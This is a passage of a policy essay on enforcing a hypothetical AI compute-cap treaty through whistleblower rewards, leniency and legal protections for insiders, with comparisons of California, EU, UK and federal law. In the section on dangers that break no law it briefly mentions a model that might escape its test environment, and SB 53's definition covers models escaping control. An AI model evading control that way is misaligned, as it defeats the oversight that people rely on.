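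Early payment also helps at trial. A defence lawyer will tell the jury that a witness who earns $10 million if the director is convicted has a reason to lie. If Tarl already has the money, she gains nothing from the verdict. Paying early means the government will sometimes pay for a case it loses, but an honest tip that leads to an acquittal may still have stopped a dangerous run.

### Leniency for participants

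The people who know most about an illicit run are usually taking part in it. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 20 and 33 percent of the whistleblowers had been complicit in what they reported. Money alone may not persuade such a person to come forward, because the report could also serve as a confession.

The Justice Department has not settled how to treat insiders who took part in the crime. A directive of 1 October 2026 told its fraud division to encourage them to make disclosures, but the programme it announced later that month excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated". The department may make an exception for those who were plainly among the least culpable. Tarl would probably qualify for the exception, since she reported soon after recognising the model, but the engineer who designed the split into four projects would not.

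Leniency means a promise not to prosecute, or a promise to ask for a lighter sentence, in return for information. It costs the government no money and is worth most to people who face prison, such as Hentzau's research director.

It is worth even more to him if he fears that someone else will report first. Suppose he and two colleagues know that the four projects are one run, and only the first to report can escape prosecution. If each colleague has a 20 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of them will is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. The more he worries about them, the more reason he has to go first, and they can reason the same way about him.

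American antitrust enforcement provides the best evidence for this approach. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation began. Nathan Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), estimated that the change raised the department's cartel detection rate by roughly 60 percent and reduced the formation of new cartels by a similar proportion. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he inferred both numbers from the pattern of discoveries over time. Cartels also consist of rival companies, which may distrust each other more than colleagues at one laboratory do.

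Leniency can be combined with a reward, but the result may look unjust. Bradley Birkenfeld, an American banker at UBS in Switzerland, told the US government how the bank helped clients evade tax. UBS paid $780 million in 2009. Birkenfeld pleaded guilty to conspiracy and went to prison, because prosecutors said he had concealed his dealings with his largest client. In 2012, shortly after his release, the Internal Revenue Service paid him $104 million. Prosecutors had a reason to punish him, but employees at other banks who were deciding whether to come forward might have given his prison sentence as much weight as the reward.

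An AI statute should state in advance what insiders can get for reporting. A junior engineer who reports promptly could receive both immunity and the full award. A manager who helped plan the run could receive immunity but no money, provided he reported before the run reached the cap. The person who ordered the run should get no more than a reduced sentence.

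## What protects an insider who reports an AI company?

A reward may take years to arrive, but Hentzau AI could dismiss Anna Tarl on the day it learned of her letter. Most whistleblower laws therefore forbid employers to retaliate against someone for reporting certain matters to certain people. An employee who reports something else, or tells the wrong person, may have no protection.

### What an AI employee risks

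In most American states, an employer can dismiss a worker without giving a reason unless a law or contract forbids it. AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest over several years, so dismissal can cost an engineer far more than her salary. It is also hard to prove why a company dismissed someone. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and not because of her objection.

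A departing employee may also have signed a confidentiality agreement, which forbids her to reveal the company's information, or a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids her to criticise the company even using only public facts. The best-known dispute over such terms began in 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI. He refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, risking nearly $2 million in vested shares. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the law offered him little protection, but OpenAI backed down after media coverage.

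That year, whistleblowers also wrote to the chair of the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) summarises their allegations that the agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities, and made them waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI says it has since corrected the agreements. An SEC rule already forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people contacting the agency about possible securities violations. The rule would help an employee who thought OpenAI had misled its investors, but not one whose only concern was a dangerous model.

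The company could also sue over trade secrets, which might include its training methods or records of how its chips were used. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Under such a law, Tarl could send Hentzau's logs to the agency but not to a newspaper. If the run was dangerous but legal, the law might not protect even a disclosure to the agency.

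Insiders face the greatest danger when their report contains classified information. An engineer who reveals national defence secrets without authorisation can get up to ten years in prison for each count under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted good motives as a defence. Staff of intelligence contractors can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. But an ordinary AI regulator might have nobody with the clearance to read a classified report, so a treaty law should name an official who has it.

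### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two such developers from public information that month, OpenAI and xAI. Hentzau's run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would not make it a frontier developer, so a treaty with a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP could not rely on SB 53 to protect people who report breaches.

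California protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. She could report, for example, that her company had published false statements about catastrophic risk or had failed to disclose a serious incident. But only "covered employees", the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks the term might include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

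The danger must also be very large. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee would have to estimate the number of victims to know whether the law protected her. The model must also give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A cyberattack that a human criminal directed would not count, however many people it harmed.

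Covered employees can take these concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. They need "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is real, so the law protects employees who are reasonably mistaken. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and a report through it needs only good faith. LawAI warns that an employee who uses this channel in good faith but without reasonable cause may have no claim for retaliation if the company identifies her.

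Under the statute, as published on FindLaw, an employee who sues must show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees. The law also forbids frontier developers to make or enforce contracts that prevent protected disclosures, which addresses much of what OpenAI's former staff complained about.

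Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that SB 53 lacks a proper set of remedies and a deadline for claims. California's general labour law fills some of these gaps, including by providing for damages. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, so a large developer would have more reason to fear a lawsuit from the employee.

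### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects many more people. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and people who work for subcontractors. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer because of a report. LawAI regrets that SB 53 does not cover relatives, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI.

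Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. To be protected, an insider needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. She can report a breach that has happened or is very likely to happen. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, a definition that fits the case of a company splitting one training run into four to stay below a threshold.

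An insider can tell her employer or go directly to the authorities. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has an online tool for whistleblowers and accepts anonymous reports. The directive protects public disclosure only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

If an insider shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had another reason. She can claim full compensation. She is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believed this was necessary to expose the breach. The directive leaves the protection of classified information to national law.

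European protection depends on where a person works. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that the directive gives enforceable rights to employees whose contracts come under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office but cannot rely on those rights if her employer dismisses her. She would have only the company's promise not to retaliate against staff who report systemic risks to the authorities, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have made by signing the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice.

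A secret training run might also fall outside the AI Act. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. If Hentzau never intended to sell its model in Europe, an employee in Paris who reported the run might have no breach of EU law to cite.

### New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the state's general labour law already protects AI workers more than California's does. It covers independent contractors and protects people who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that significant harm to one person is enough. The worker must usually try to tell her employer before she contacts a public body. If the employer retaliates, she can sue to get her job back and recover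 lost pay, and for punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful or malicious.

Illinois' SB 315, which takes effect on the same day, follows California's model for covered employees and adds the state's emergency management agency to the offices they can contact. It also forbids retaliation against anyone who discloses a violation of the Act in good faith. It does not limit whom they may tell, which METR thinks may protect someone who goes to the press.

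Britain has no whistleblower law specific to AI. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker, including agency staff and some contractors, can report a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. She must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these and that disclosing it is in the public interest. The Act covers crimes committed abroad under foreign law, which would help an engineer in London who discovered an illicit training run in Ruritania.

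A British worker can report outside the company to a regulator on an official list or, under stricter conditions, to the press. But Britain has no single AI regulator, so she would have to guess which regulator to approach. If her employer dismisses her for the report, her compensation has no upper limit, and any contract term that forbids a protected disclosure is void. She loses this protection if the disclosure is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

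### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is a bipartisan bill in the U.S. Congress that would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide. Its sponsor is Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee.

An insider could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The last of these doesn't have to involve a violation of law or a minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the same standard for decades to protect government employees.

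The bill requires only a reasonable belief. Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their managers. The bill does not cover reports to journalists or international bodies, so a letter to a treaty's inspectors would not be protected.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal jury if the department did not decide it within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. If Tarl earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, double back pay would give her $900,000, much less than the $5 million in unvested shares she could lose. The bill does not mention shares, so she would have to persuade the court to count them as pay or as part of her other losses. No contract could take these rights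 away or force her into arbitration first.

The bill offers no reward. Luskin explains that Congress typically provides rewards only when it sets general standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. She would also like the bill to cover companies that ignore their own safety procedures. California already does this for large developers, because breaking a published safety framework violates SB 53.

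The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions has jurisdiction over the bill. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

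In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). One senator can block this by objecting, as happened to several other bills, according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). Grassley's attempt failed, and his bill was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

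The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful AI systems, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the final version also displaced the states' whistleblower clauses, employees would depend on whatever protection Congress put in their place.

### Dangers that break no law

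In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face incident to illustrate the problem. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who realised beforehand that a model might escape its test environment and warned the government. A separate federal statute protects employees of government contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Several AI companies have government contracts, but a court might require a connection between the contract and the danger.

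| Law | Who has protection | Dangers that break no law | Who outside the company can receive a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees | Catastrophic risks only, and only for safety-related staff | Government agencies |
| New York | Employees and contractors | Substantial danger to public health or safety | Public bodies |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Employees | As in California | Government agencies, perhaps the press |
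| EU directive | Employees, contractors and many others | Generally not covered | National authorities, the AI Office, the public in some cases |
| United Kingdom | Workers, including some contractors | Danger to anyone's health or safety | Listed regulators, the press in some cases |
| Federal bill, pending | Employees and contractors | Substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

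A clear treaty crime would give Tarl a specific violation to report. If Congress made it illegal to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP without approval, any employee in California could report a suspected breach, whatever their job. The exception for trade secrets would apply too. Tarl would only have to estimate the size of the training run, not predict how many people the model might kill. If she calculated 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the true figure was 9 × 10²⁴, she would still be protected as long as her belief was reasonable.

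If the run were a crime, the official who received her letter could also act on it by asking a judge for a warrant. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law.

To protect early reports, the law would also have to punish attempts. Hentzau's run is still below the cap on the tenth day, so if attempts were legal, the company's lawyers could argue that Tarl had reported a legal project.

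A researcher who learned of a dangerous model trained below the cap would have no treaty violation to report. A law implementing the treaty should therefore protect reports of substantial and specific danger as well as reports of crimes.

### People the law would still miss

Contractors in California would remain exposed to retaliation, even though AI companies often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. The federal bill would protect independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the covered person for her work. If Hentzau hired an outside testing firm and then pressed it to remove an employee who had reported a problem, Hentzau could argue that it was never her employer. It could also decline to renew the firm's contract. A treaty law could close this gap by forbidding anyone to retaliate against individuals or firms.

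Foreign staff who lose their jobs can also lose their right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled foreigners, generally has 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave. Under the federal bill, she might have to wait 180 days before she could go to court. The law could instead let her stay and work until her case ended.

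Employees in overseas offices may have no claim under American law. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected the claim of a Taiwanese compliance officer who worked for Siemens in China, because the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation did not apply abroad. Grassley's bill does not mention work outside the United States, so a court might interpret it the same way.

An insider who took part in the violation could still be prosecuted for it. Whistleblower laws restrain employers, not prosecutors, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers immunity for the crime. The company might also have a lawful reason to dismiss the insider. If the engineer who designed Hentzau's four-project plan reported it, Hentzau could say that it dismissed her for helping to break the law. She would need a separate promise of leniency, and the statute would have to specify whether her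 employer could still punish her for what she had confessed.

### The employers' case

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A competitor can use a stolen training method for years, and a leaked model can never be recovered. An AI treaty would make some of this secrecy more important, because better algorithms weaken a cap on computation. If Tarl proved her case by posting Hentzau's training code online, she might help other companies build dangerous models without exceeding the cap.

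This argument is strong against unlimited public disclosure but weak against reports to officials who must keep them confidential. Tarl could prove the violation with job logs and chip counts, and would rarely need to hand over the code. The need for secrecy also cannot justify a non-disparagement agreement that stops former staff from criticising a company using public facts.

Employers can also argue that internal reports solve problems faster. If a software error pushed a legal run towards the cap, a manager could stop it in minutes, while a government agency might not read the report for days. Colleagues who understand the system can correct a mistaken report before it leads to an investigation. LawAI gives similar reasons for supporting SB 53's internal channel. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates and tell its officers and directors about the reports every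 quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them.

But an internal report is dangerous when a manager ordered the violation. If Tarl told Hentzau's research director what she had found, he could delete the logs or move the model abroad before the agency knew anything was wrong. Even an anonymous report might identify her if only three engineers had access to the third project. SB 53, the EU directive and Grassley's bill all let employees go straight to the authorities. New York generally expects them to try the employer first, but makes an exception if they reasonably believe a supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the violation. If a treaty law required internal reporting for accidental breaches, it would need the same exception.

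## What if a government orders or shelters the violation?

The laws described so far work only if Ruritania's government is willing and able to stop Hentzau AI. It may be willing but lack the prosecutors and technical experts. It may have both but protect Hentzau because it hopes to use the model. Or its defence ministry may run the project, so that everyone who breaks the treaty is obeying the government. Foreign courts can sometimes step in when a government cannot or will not prosecute. They can do much less against a government's own project, and other countries may need insiders just to learn that it exists.

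### The duty to extradite or prosecute

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, treaties against hijacking, torture and several other crimes require a state to extradite or prosecute any suspect found on its territory. A government with no AI experts could meet this duty at little expense by extraditing Hentzau's research director.

The duty can take decades to produce a trial. Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, fled to Senegal in 1990. Belgium, where some of his victims lived, asked for his extradition, but for years Senegal neither handed him over nor tried him. In 2012 the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, ruled that Senegal had broken the UN's torture convention and that a shortage of money was no excuse. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016, 26 years after he fled. An AI treaty would need a deadline for extraditing or prosecuting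 a suspect, and it should require the host country to keep him away from large training runs while it decides which to do.

An unwilling government can also abuse the choice by trying its own agents and acquitting them. After a bomb destroyed a passenger jet over Lockerbie in 1988, the United States and Britain accused two Libyans. Libya insisted that an aviation treaty let it try them at home. It surrendered them only in 1999, after years of UN Security Council sanctions, and Scottish judges sitting in the Netherlands convicted one of them. This method would not work against a country that can veto Security Council sanctions.

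Another country can bring its own case if its law gives it extraterritorial jurisdiction. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad, but a state can also claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that use its banks or stock exchanges. American prosecutors used such powers against the French engineering company Alstom, which had paid bribes in Indonesia and elsewhere. They had one of its managers, Frédéric Pierucci, arrested at a New York airport in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $772 million the next year. France, which had rarely punished its companies for bribery abroad, adopted a stricter law in 2016. If Hentzau's director stays in Ruritania, a foreign prosecutor cannot have him arrested, but he would have to give up foreign travel, and Hentzau could lose whatever it owns abroad.

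### Uneven prosecution under the Anti-Bribery Convention

Bribery provides unusually good figures on how differently governments enforce the same treaty crime. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, oversees a 1997 convention that obliges its members to punish people and companies who bribe foreign officials. The OECD (2022) published the number of criminal sanctions in each country from 1999 to the end of 2021. Here are ten of the larger exporters:

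| Country | Share of world exports | Individuals punished | Companies punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7.3% | 354 | 12 |
| United States | 9.0% | 122 | 155 |
| United Kingdom | 3.1% | 25 | 16 |
| South Korea | 2.7% | 25 | 9 |
| France | 3.2% | 23 | 23 |
| Japan | 3.3% | 13 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 3.1% | 2 | 9 |
| Ireland | 2.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 2.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Mexico | 1.9% | 0 | 0 |

Germany and the United States punished 476 of the 687 individuals on the full list, or 69 percent, although they accounted for only a quarter of the members' exports. Nineteen of the 44 members at the time had not criminally sanctioned anyone.

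The comparison is rough, because exports measure opportunities for bribery rather than bribery. The German total also includes cases that ended without a conviction after the accused met a condition, such as paying money to a charity. But France and the Netherlands export about the same amount, and France punished 23 individuals while the Netherlands punished two. Finnish courts convicted nobody, but they acquitted 18 people and four companies, so Finland's prosecutors were evidently willing to bring cases even though they could not win them.

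By the end of 2024, the totals had risen to 752 individuals and 315 companies sanctioned, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights on how the worlds largest economies are combatting* (2026). Sixteen of the 46 members at that time had still imposed no sanctions. The rate for individuals had fallen from about 30 a year to about 22, and most of the recent growth came from cases against companies, which often settle without a trial.

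Those figures end just before the United States, the convention's most active enforcer, changed its policy. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American law against foreign bribery because, according to *Executive Order 14209* (2025), prosecutors had stretched the law in ways that harmed American interests. The Race to the Bottom's *A New Day for Foreign Bribery Cases* (2025) reports that the Justice Department resumed enforcement in June, but tailored it to cases that protect the interests of American firms.

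Article 5 of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention forbids considerations of national economic interest to influence investigations and prosecutions. Bonucci and Maia Daniel (2026), in *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*, argue that a country that goes easy on its own exporters gives every other member a reason to do the same, which brings back the problem the convention was meant to solve. The temptation to be lenient would be stronger under an AI treaty, because a government might believe that an illegal model would give it a lead over every rival, while a bribe may win only one contract.

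The OECD's main answer to weak enforcement is peer review. Officials from other member countries examine each government's record and publish their findings even if that government objects, but they cannot force it to act. Three years after its 2022 review, Spain had fully carried out only 15 of its 70 recommendations and had failed to address 34, according to the National Law Review's *Spain’s Wavering Commitment to Anti-Corruption Enforcement* (2025). Reviewers also seem to find it easier to get laws changed than to get anyone prosecuted. Belgium improved its laws after a 2013 review but had since convicted only five individuals and no companies, as Belga News Agency's *OECD: Belgium must strengthen fight against foreign bribery* reported.

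Mark Pieth, a former chair of the group that runs the reviews, is more positive. According to a machine-generated summary in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Transcript and Summary of Webinar on Challenges Facing the OECD Antibribery Convention* (2026), he credits the group with forcing Britain and Sweden to reverse political decisions to drop bribery cases. He may give the group too much credit in Britain's case. In 2006 British investigators dropped an inquiry into BAE Systems' arms sales to Saudi Arabia after the Saudis threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism, and never reopened it. Britain did pass a much tougher bribery law in 2010, after years of criticism from the group.

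Reviewers of an AI treaty could learn little from the number of prosecutions in each country. Few companies can afford a very large training run, so zero prosecutions might mean zero violations. Reviewers would have to ask what each government did with the tips it received and why it closed particular investigations. Bonucci and Maia Daniel warn that figures reported by governments become unreliable just when a government stops enforcing the law, and would have reviewers check them against press reports and information from outside groups. They suggest that people who report a lack of enforcement do so through an established organisation, because those people may face retaliation themselves.

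### When the government runs the project

Suppose Ruritania's president has Hentzau's chips moved to a military base and orders the company's engineers to train a model above the cap for the army. The country's prosecutors answer to the government that gave the order. Even in a country with independent courts, those responsible might escape punishment. An American president can pardon anyone for a federal crime, and the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that former presidents have at least presumptive immunity from prosecution for their official acts.

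A foreign court would first have to decide whether the accused has immunity. While in office, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister cannot be tried in another country's courts for any crime. In 2002 the International Court of Justice ordered Belgium to cancel its arrest warrant for Congo's foreign minister. Lower officials have a narrower immunity, which covers only their official acts but continues after they leave office. Ordering a training run for the army would look like an official act.

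This narrower immunity has exceptions. In 1999 Britain's highest court held that Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, could be extradited to Spain for torture. Several judges reasoned that the torture convention is aimed at officials, so states that joined it could not also have meant to protect them. Negotiators of an AI treaty could avoid this dispute by stating that its crimes apply to officials and that members waive this immunity, though sitting presidents would still be immune from prosecution in foreign courts.

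Governments sometimes prosecute each other's agents anyway. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, was trying to obtain secrets about aircraft engines when Belgian police arrested him in 2018 at America's request. A court in Ohio sentenced him to 20 years, but he went home in 2024 in a prisoner exchange. Prosecutors could have him arrested only because he had left China, and his government could still bargain for his release.

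The engineers at the base would say that they were following orders. The Nuremberg tribunal could treat superior orders as a reason for a lighter sentence but not as a defence. The International Criminal Court's statute does allow the defence for war crimes if the accused had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, but an order to start a job on 20,000 chips looks routine, so most of the engineers would probably have a defence under that rule. An AI treaty could rule out the defence, as the torture convention does, but it would be fairer to do so only for people who knew that the run broke the treaty.

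Secrecy law also protects the project, by making it a crime to report it. Under the Espionage Act, an American who passes defence secrets to a foreign government can face life in prison. China punishes giving state secrets to foreigners with up to life in prison, or death in the most serious cases. Once Hentzau moves to the military base, Anna Tarl could be prosecuted for sending a letter that the law used to protect.

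### Making individuals answerable internationally

The Harvard–Sussex Program's draft convention on chemical and biological weapons was meant to reach people whose own government is behind the crime. It would have applied to anyone who knowingly developed, produced or used such weapons, or ordered someone else to, regardless of nationality or rank. It ruled out the defences of official capacity, superior orders and obedience to national law, though a person who reasonably believed that the convention allowed their conduct could say so at trial. Any member that found a suspect on its territory would have had to extradite or prosecute them.

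This plan needed no new court, but it needed enough countries to join that a suspect would have few safe places to visit, and each country had to give its judges power over crimes with no connection to it. No group of governments ever took the draft into formal negotiations, probably in part because it would have exposed their own officials, weapons scientists and soldiers to arrest abroad. Governments were ready to criminalise private weapons programmes, which threatened all of them, and in 2004 the Security Council ordered every state to pass laws against weapons of mass destruction in Resolution 1540. But the order concerns only "non-State actors", which it defines as people not acting under the lawful authority of a state.

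In a footnote to MIRI's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues raise the possibility that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop artificial superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". The International Criminal Court can already try people for crimes against humanity. Its statute gives no immunity to presidents or ministers, and a national pardon would not bind the court.

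The present definition of crimes against humanity does not fit AI development. It covers acts such as murder, enslavement and torture, committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. Training a model is not such an attack, even if the model later attacks people. The proposed mental element, an intent to build a superintelligence at humanity's expense, would also be very hard to prove, because most developers sincerely think their work will benefit people. A rule against knowingly exceeding an agreed cap would be much easier to apply, though it might seem too technical to be listed alongside genocide.

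Two thirds of the court's members would have to adopt the change, and it would apply only to those that then accepted it. Neither the United States nor China is a member. The crime of aggression is a discouraging precedent, because it was in the 1998 statute but the court could not try anyone for it until 2018. The court also has no police. When President Putin visited Mongolia in 2024, Mongolia received him as a guest, although it is a member and the court had issued a warrant for his arrest.

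A separate treaty on crimes against humanity may offer another opportunity. The UN General Assembly has agreed to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate it. But the draft copies the court's definition almost word for word, and the treaty's supporters are unlikely to risk it by adding an offence that the leading AI powers would resist.

### Societal verification

If courts cannot reach a state's own project, other states can still respond with sanctions or other measures an AI treaty allows, but they first have to find out about the project. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 once it seemed clear that Germany would not build a bomb. In the 1990s he promoted societal verification, in which citizens, above all scientists, would watch for violations of a disarmament treaty and report them. Inspectors could never rule out that a country had kept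 a few warheads, but its leaders would always run the risk that someone who knew about them would report it. Rotblat wanted states to make reporting a legal right and a civic duty.

A group of lawyers, scientists and campaigners put the idea into legal form in the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention of 1997. Costa Rica circulated the text at the United Nations, and a revised version followed in 2007. The convention would require people to report violations to an international agency, even if secrecy laws or employment contracts forbade it. A state could not prosecute someone for reporting in good faith, and other member states would have to offer asylum if the person was in danger. States with nuclear weapons have never agreed to negotiate on this basis. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which other countries adopted in 2017, requires criminal penalties but has no comparable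 rules on citizen reporting.

Mordechai Vanunu, the best-known nuclear whistleblower, had none of these protections. He was a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site near Dimona, where he took photographs that he carried abroad after losing his job. The *Sunday Times* had experts examine them and published his story in October 1986. By then an Israeli agent had lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and took him back to Israel by ship. An Israeli court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial. He served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement, and after his release in 2004 the government forbade him to leave the country. Norway considered giving him asylum that year but refused.

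Vanunu's evidence persuaded many experts that Israel had far more warheads than they had thought, but no inspection followed. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the site did not violate the treaty, and no outside body had a right to enter.

Vladimir Pasechnik's report had more effect. He ran a laboratory in the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme and defected to Britain in 1989. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning such weapons, and the American and British governments used his information to press for visits to the laboratories. During the 1991 visits, the Soviet hosts evaded many questions, but President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme the next year. Britain was willing to protect Pasechnik, and both governments could cite the treaty.

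### Article X of MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues point out that neither the nuclear treaty nor its inspection system protects an informant whose own government retaliates. Article X of their draft AI treaty tries to provide that protection. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and public officials who in good faith give credible information about a completed, attempted or planned violation, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction.

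Members would have to prevent informants from being dismissed, threatened, prosecuted, imprisoned or stripped of their visas for making a protected report. Any contract term forbidding such a report would be void. The same protection would cover relatives and close associates who help the informant or are in danger because of the report. Protecting relatives matters most where a government might arrest a researcher's parents to make her come home.

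An informant could use a national channel or report directly to the treaty's technical body, anonymously if she wished. Members would offer her family asylum, issue travel documents and arrange a safe journey. Mistreating an informant would itself violate the treaty, and the treaty's Executive Council could then demand extra monitoring, require the state to give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Promising informants asylum would need new law. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution for reasons such as political opinion, and a government could claim it was merely prosecuting a leak. Scher and colleagues accept that the convention might need an amendment or a supplement. They also cite American programmes that treated people with valuable knowledge as a special case. A 1949 law allowed the admission of up to 100 defectors a year with their families,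 and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both helped people who were able to leave their country, but an informant whose government has taken her passport would need the treaty body or a friendly embassy to help her get out before she could benefit from asylum.

The draft's confidentiality and information-sharing rules also seriously conflict. The technical body must keep an informant's identity secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary, but another paragraph requires it to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a hidden Chinese project, the body would have to send her report to Beijing. Even without her name, the details might show which of a few people had written it. The drafters should exempt informants' reports from the sharing rule, at least until inspectors have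 reached the site.

### How many people would have to stay silent?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers for checking compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips' network or power supply. The other three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The whistleblower programmes would take narrow, confidential reports, so that an informant could reveal a violation without publishing a company's code.

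Whistleblower programmes are simple and need no new technology, so states could start them while engineers were still developing the devices. But Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a project has and how loyal they are. Scher and Thiergart were more confident that such programmes would work. The arithmetic shows why reasonable people can disagree. If each person who knows about a project has the same small chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is:

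| People who know | Each has a 1% chance of reporting | Each has a 0.1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

Scher and colleagues think that the people critical to the most advanced AI development probably number in the hundreds. A government that wanted to keep its project secret could use fewer of them, hide the purpose from the rest, and choose those it trusted most. These precautions would slow the work. Fear of disclosure can therefore hold back a secret project even if nobody reports it, and may deter a leader from starting one.

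The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reason not to count on insiders to report a government's violation. It employed tens of thousands of people, though many did not know its purpose, and ran for about 15 years before Pasechnik defected. The chance that any given worker would report it must have been far below 0.1 percent. AI researchers might be more willing to speak, because some believe that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own families. A government could remove much of that advantage by recruiting only people who dismissed the danger.

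### Repression, payment and planted reports

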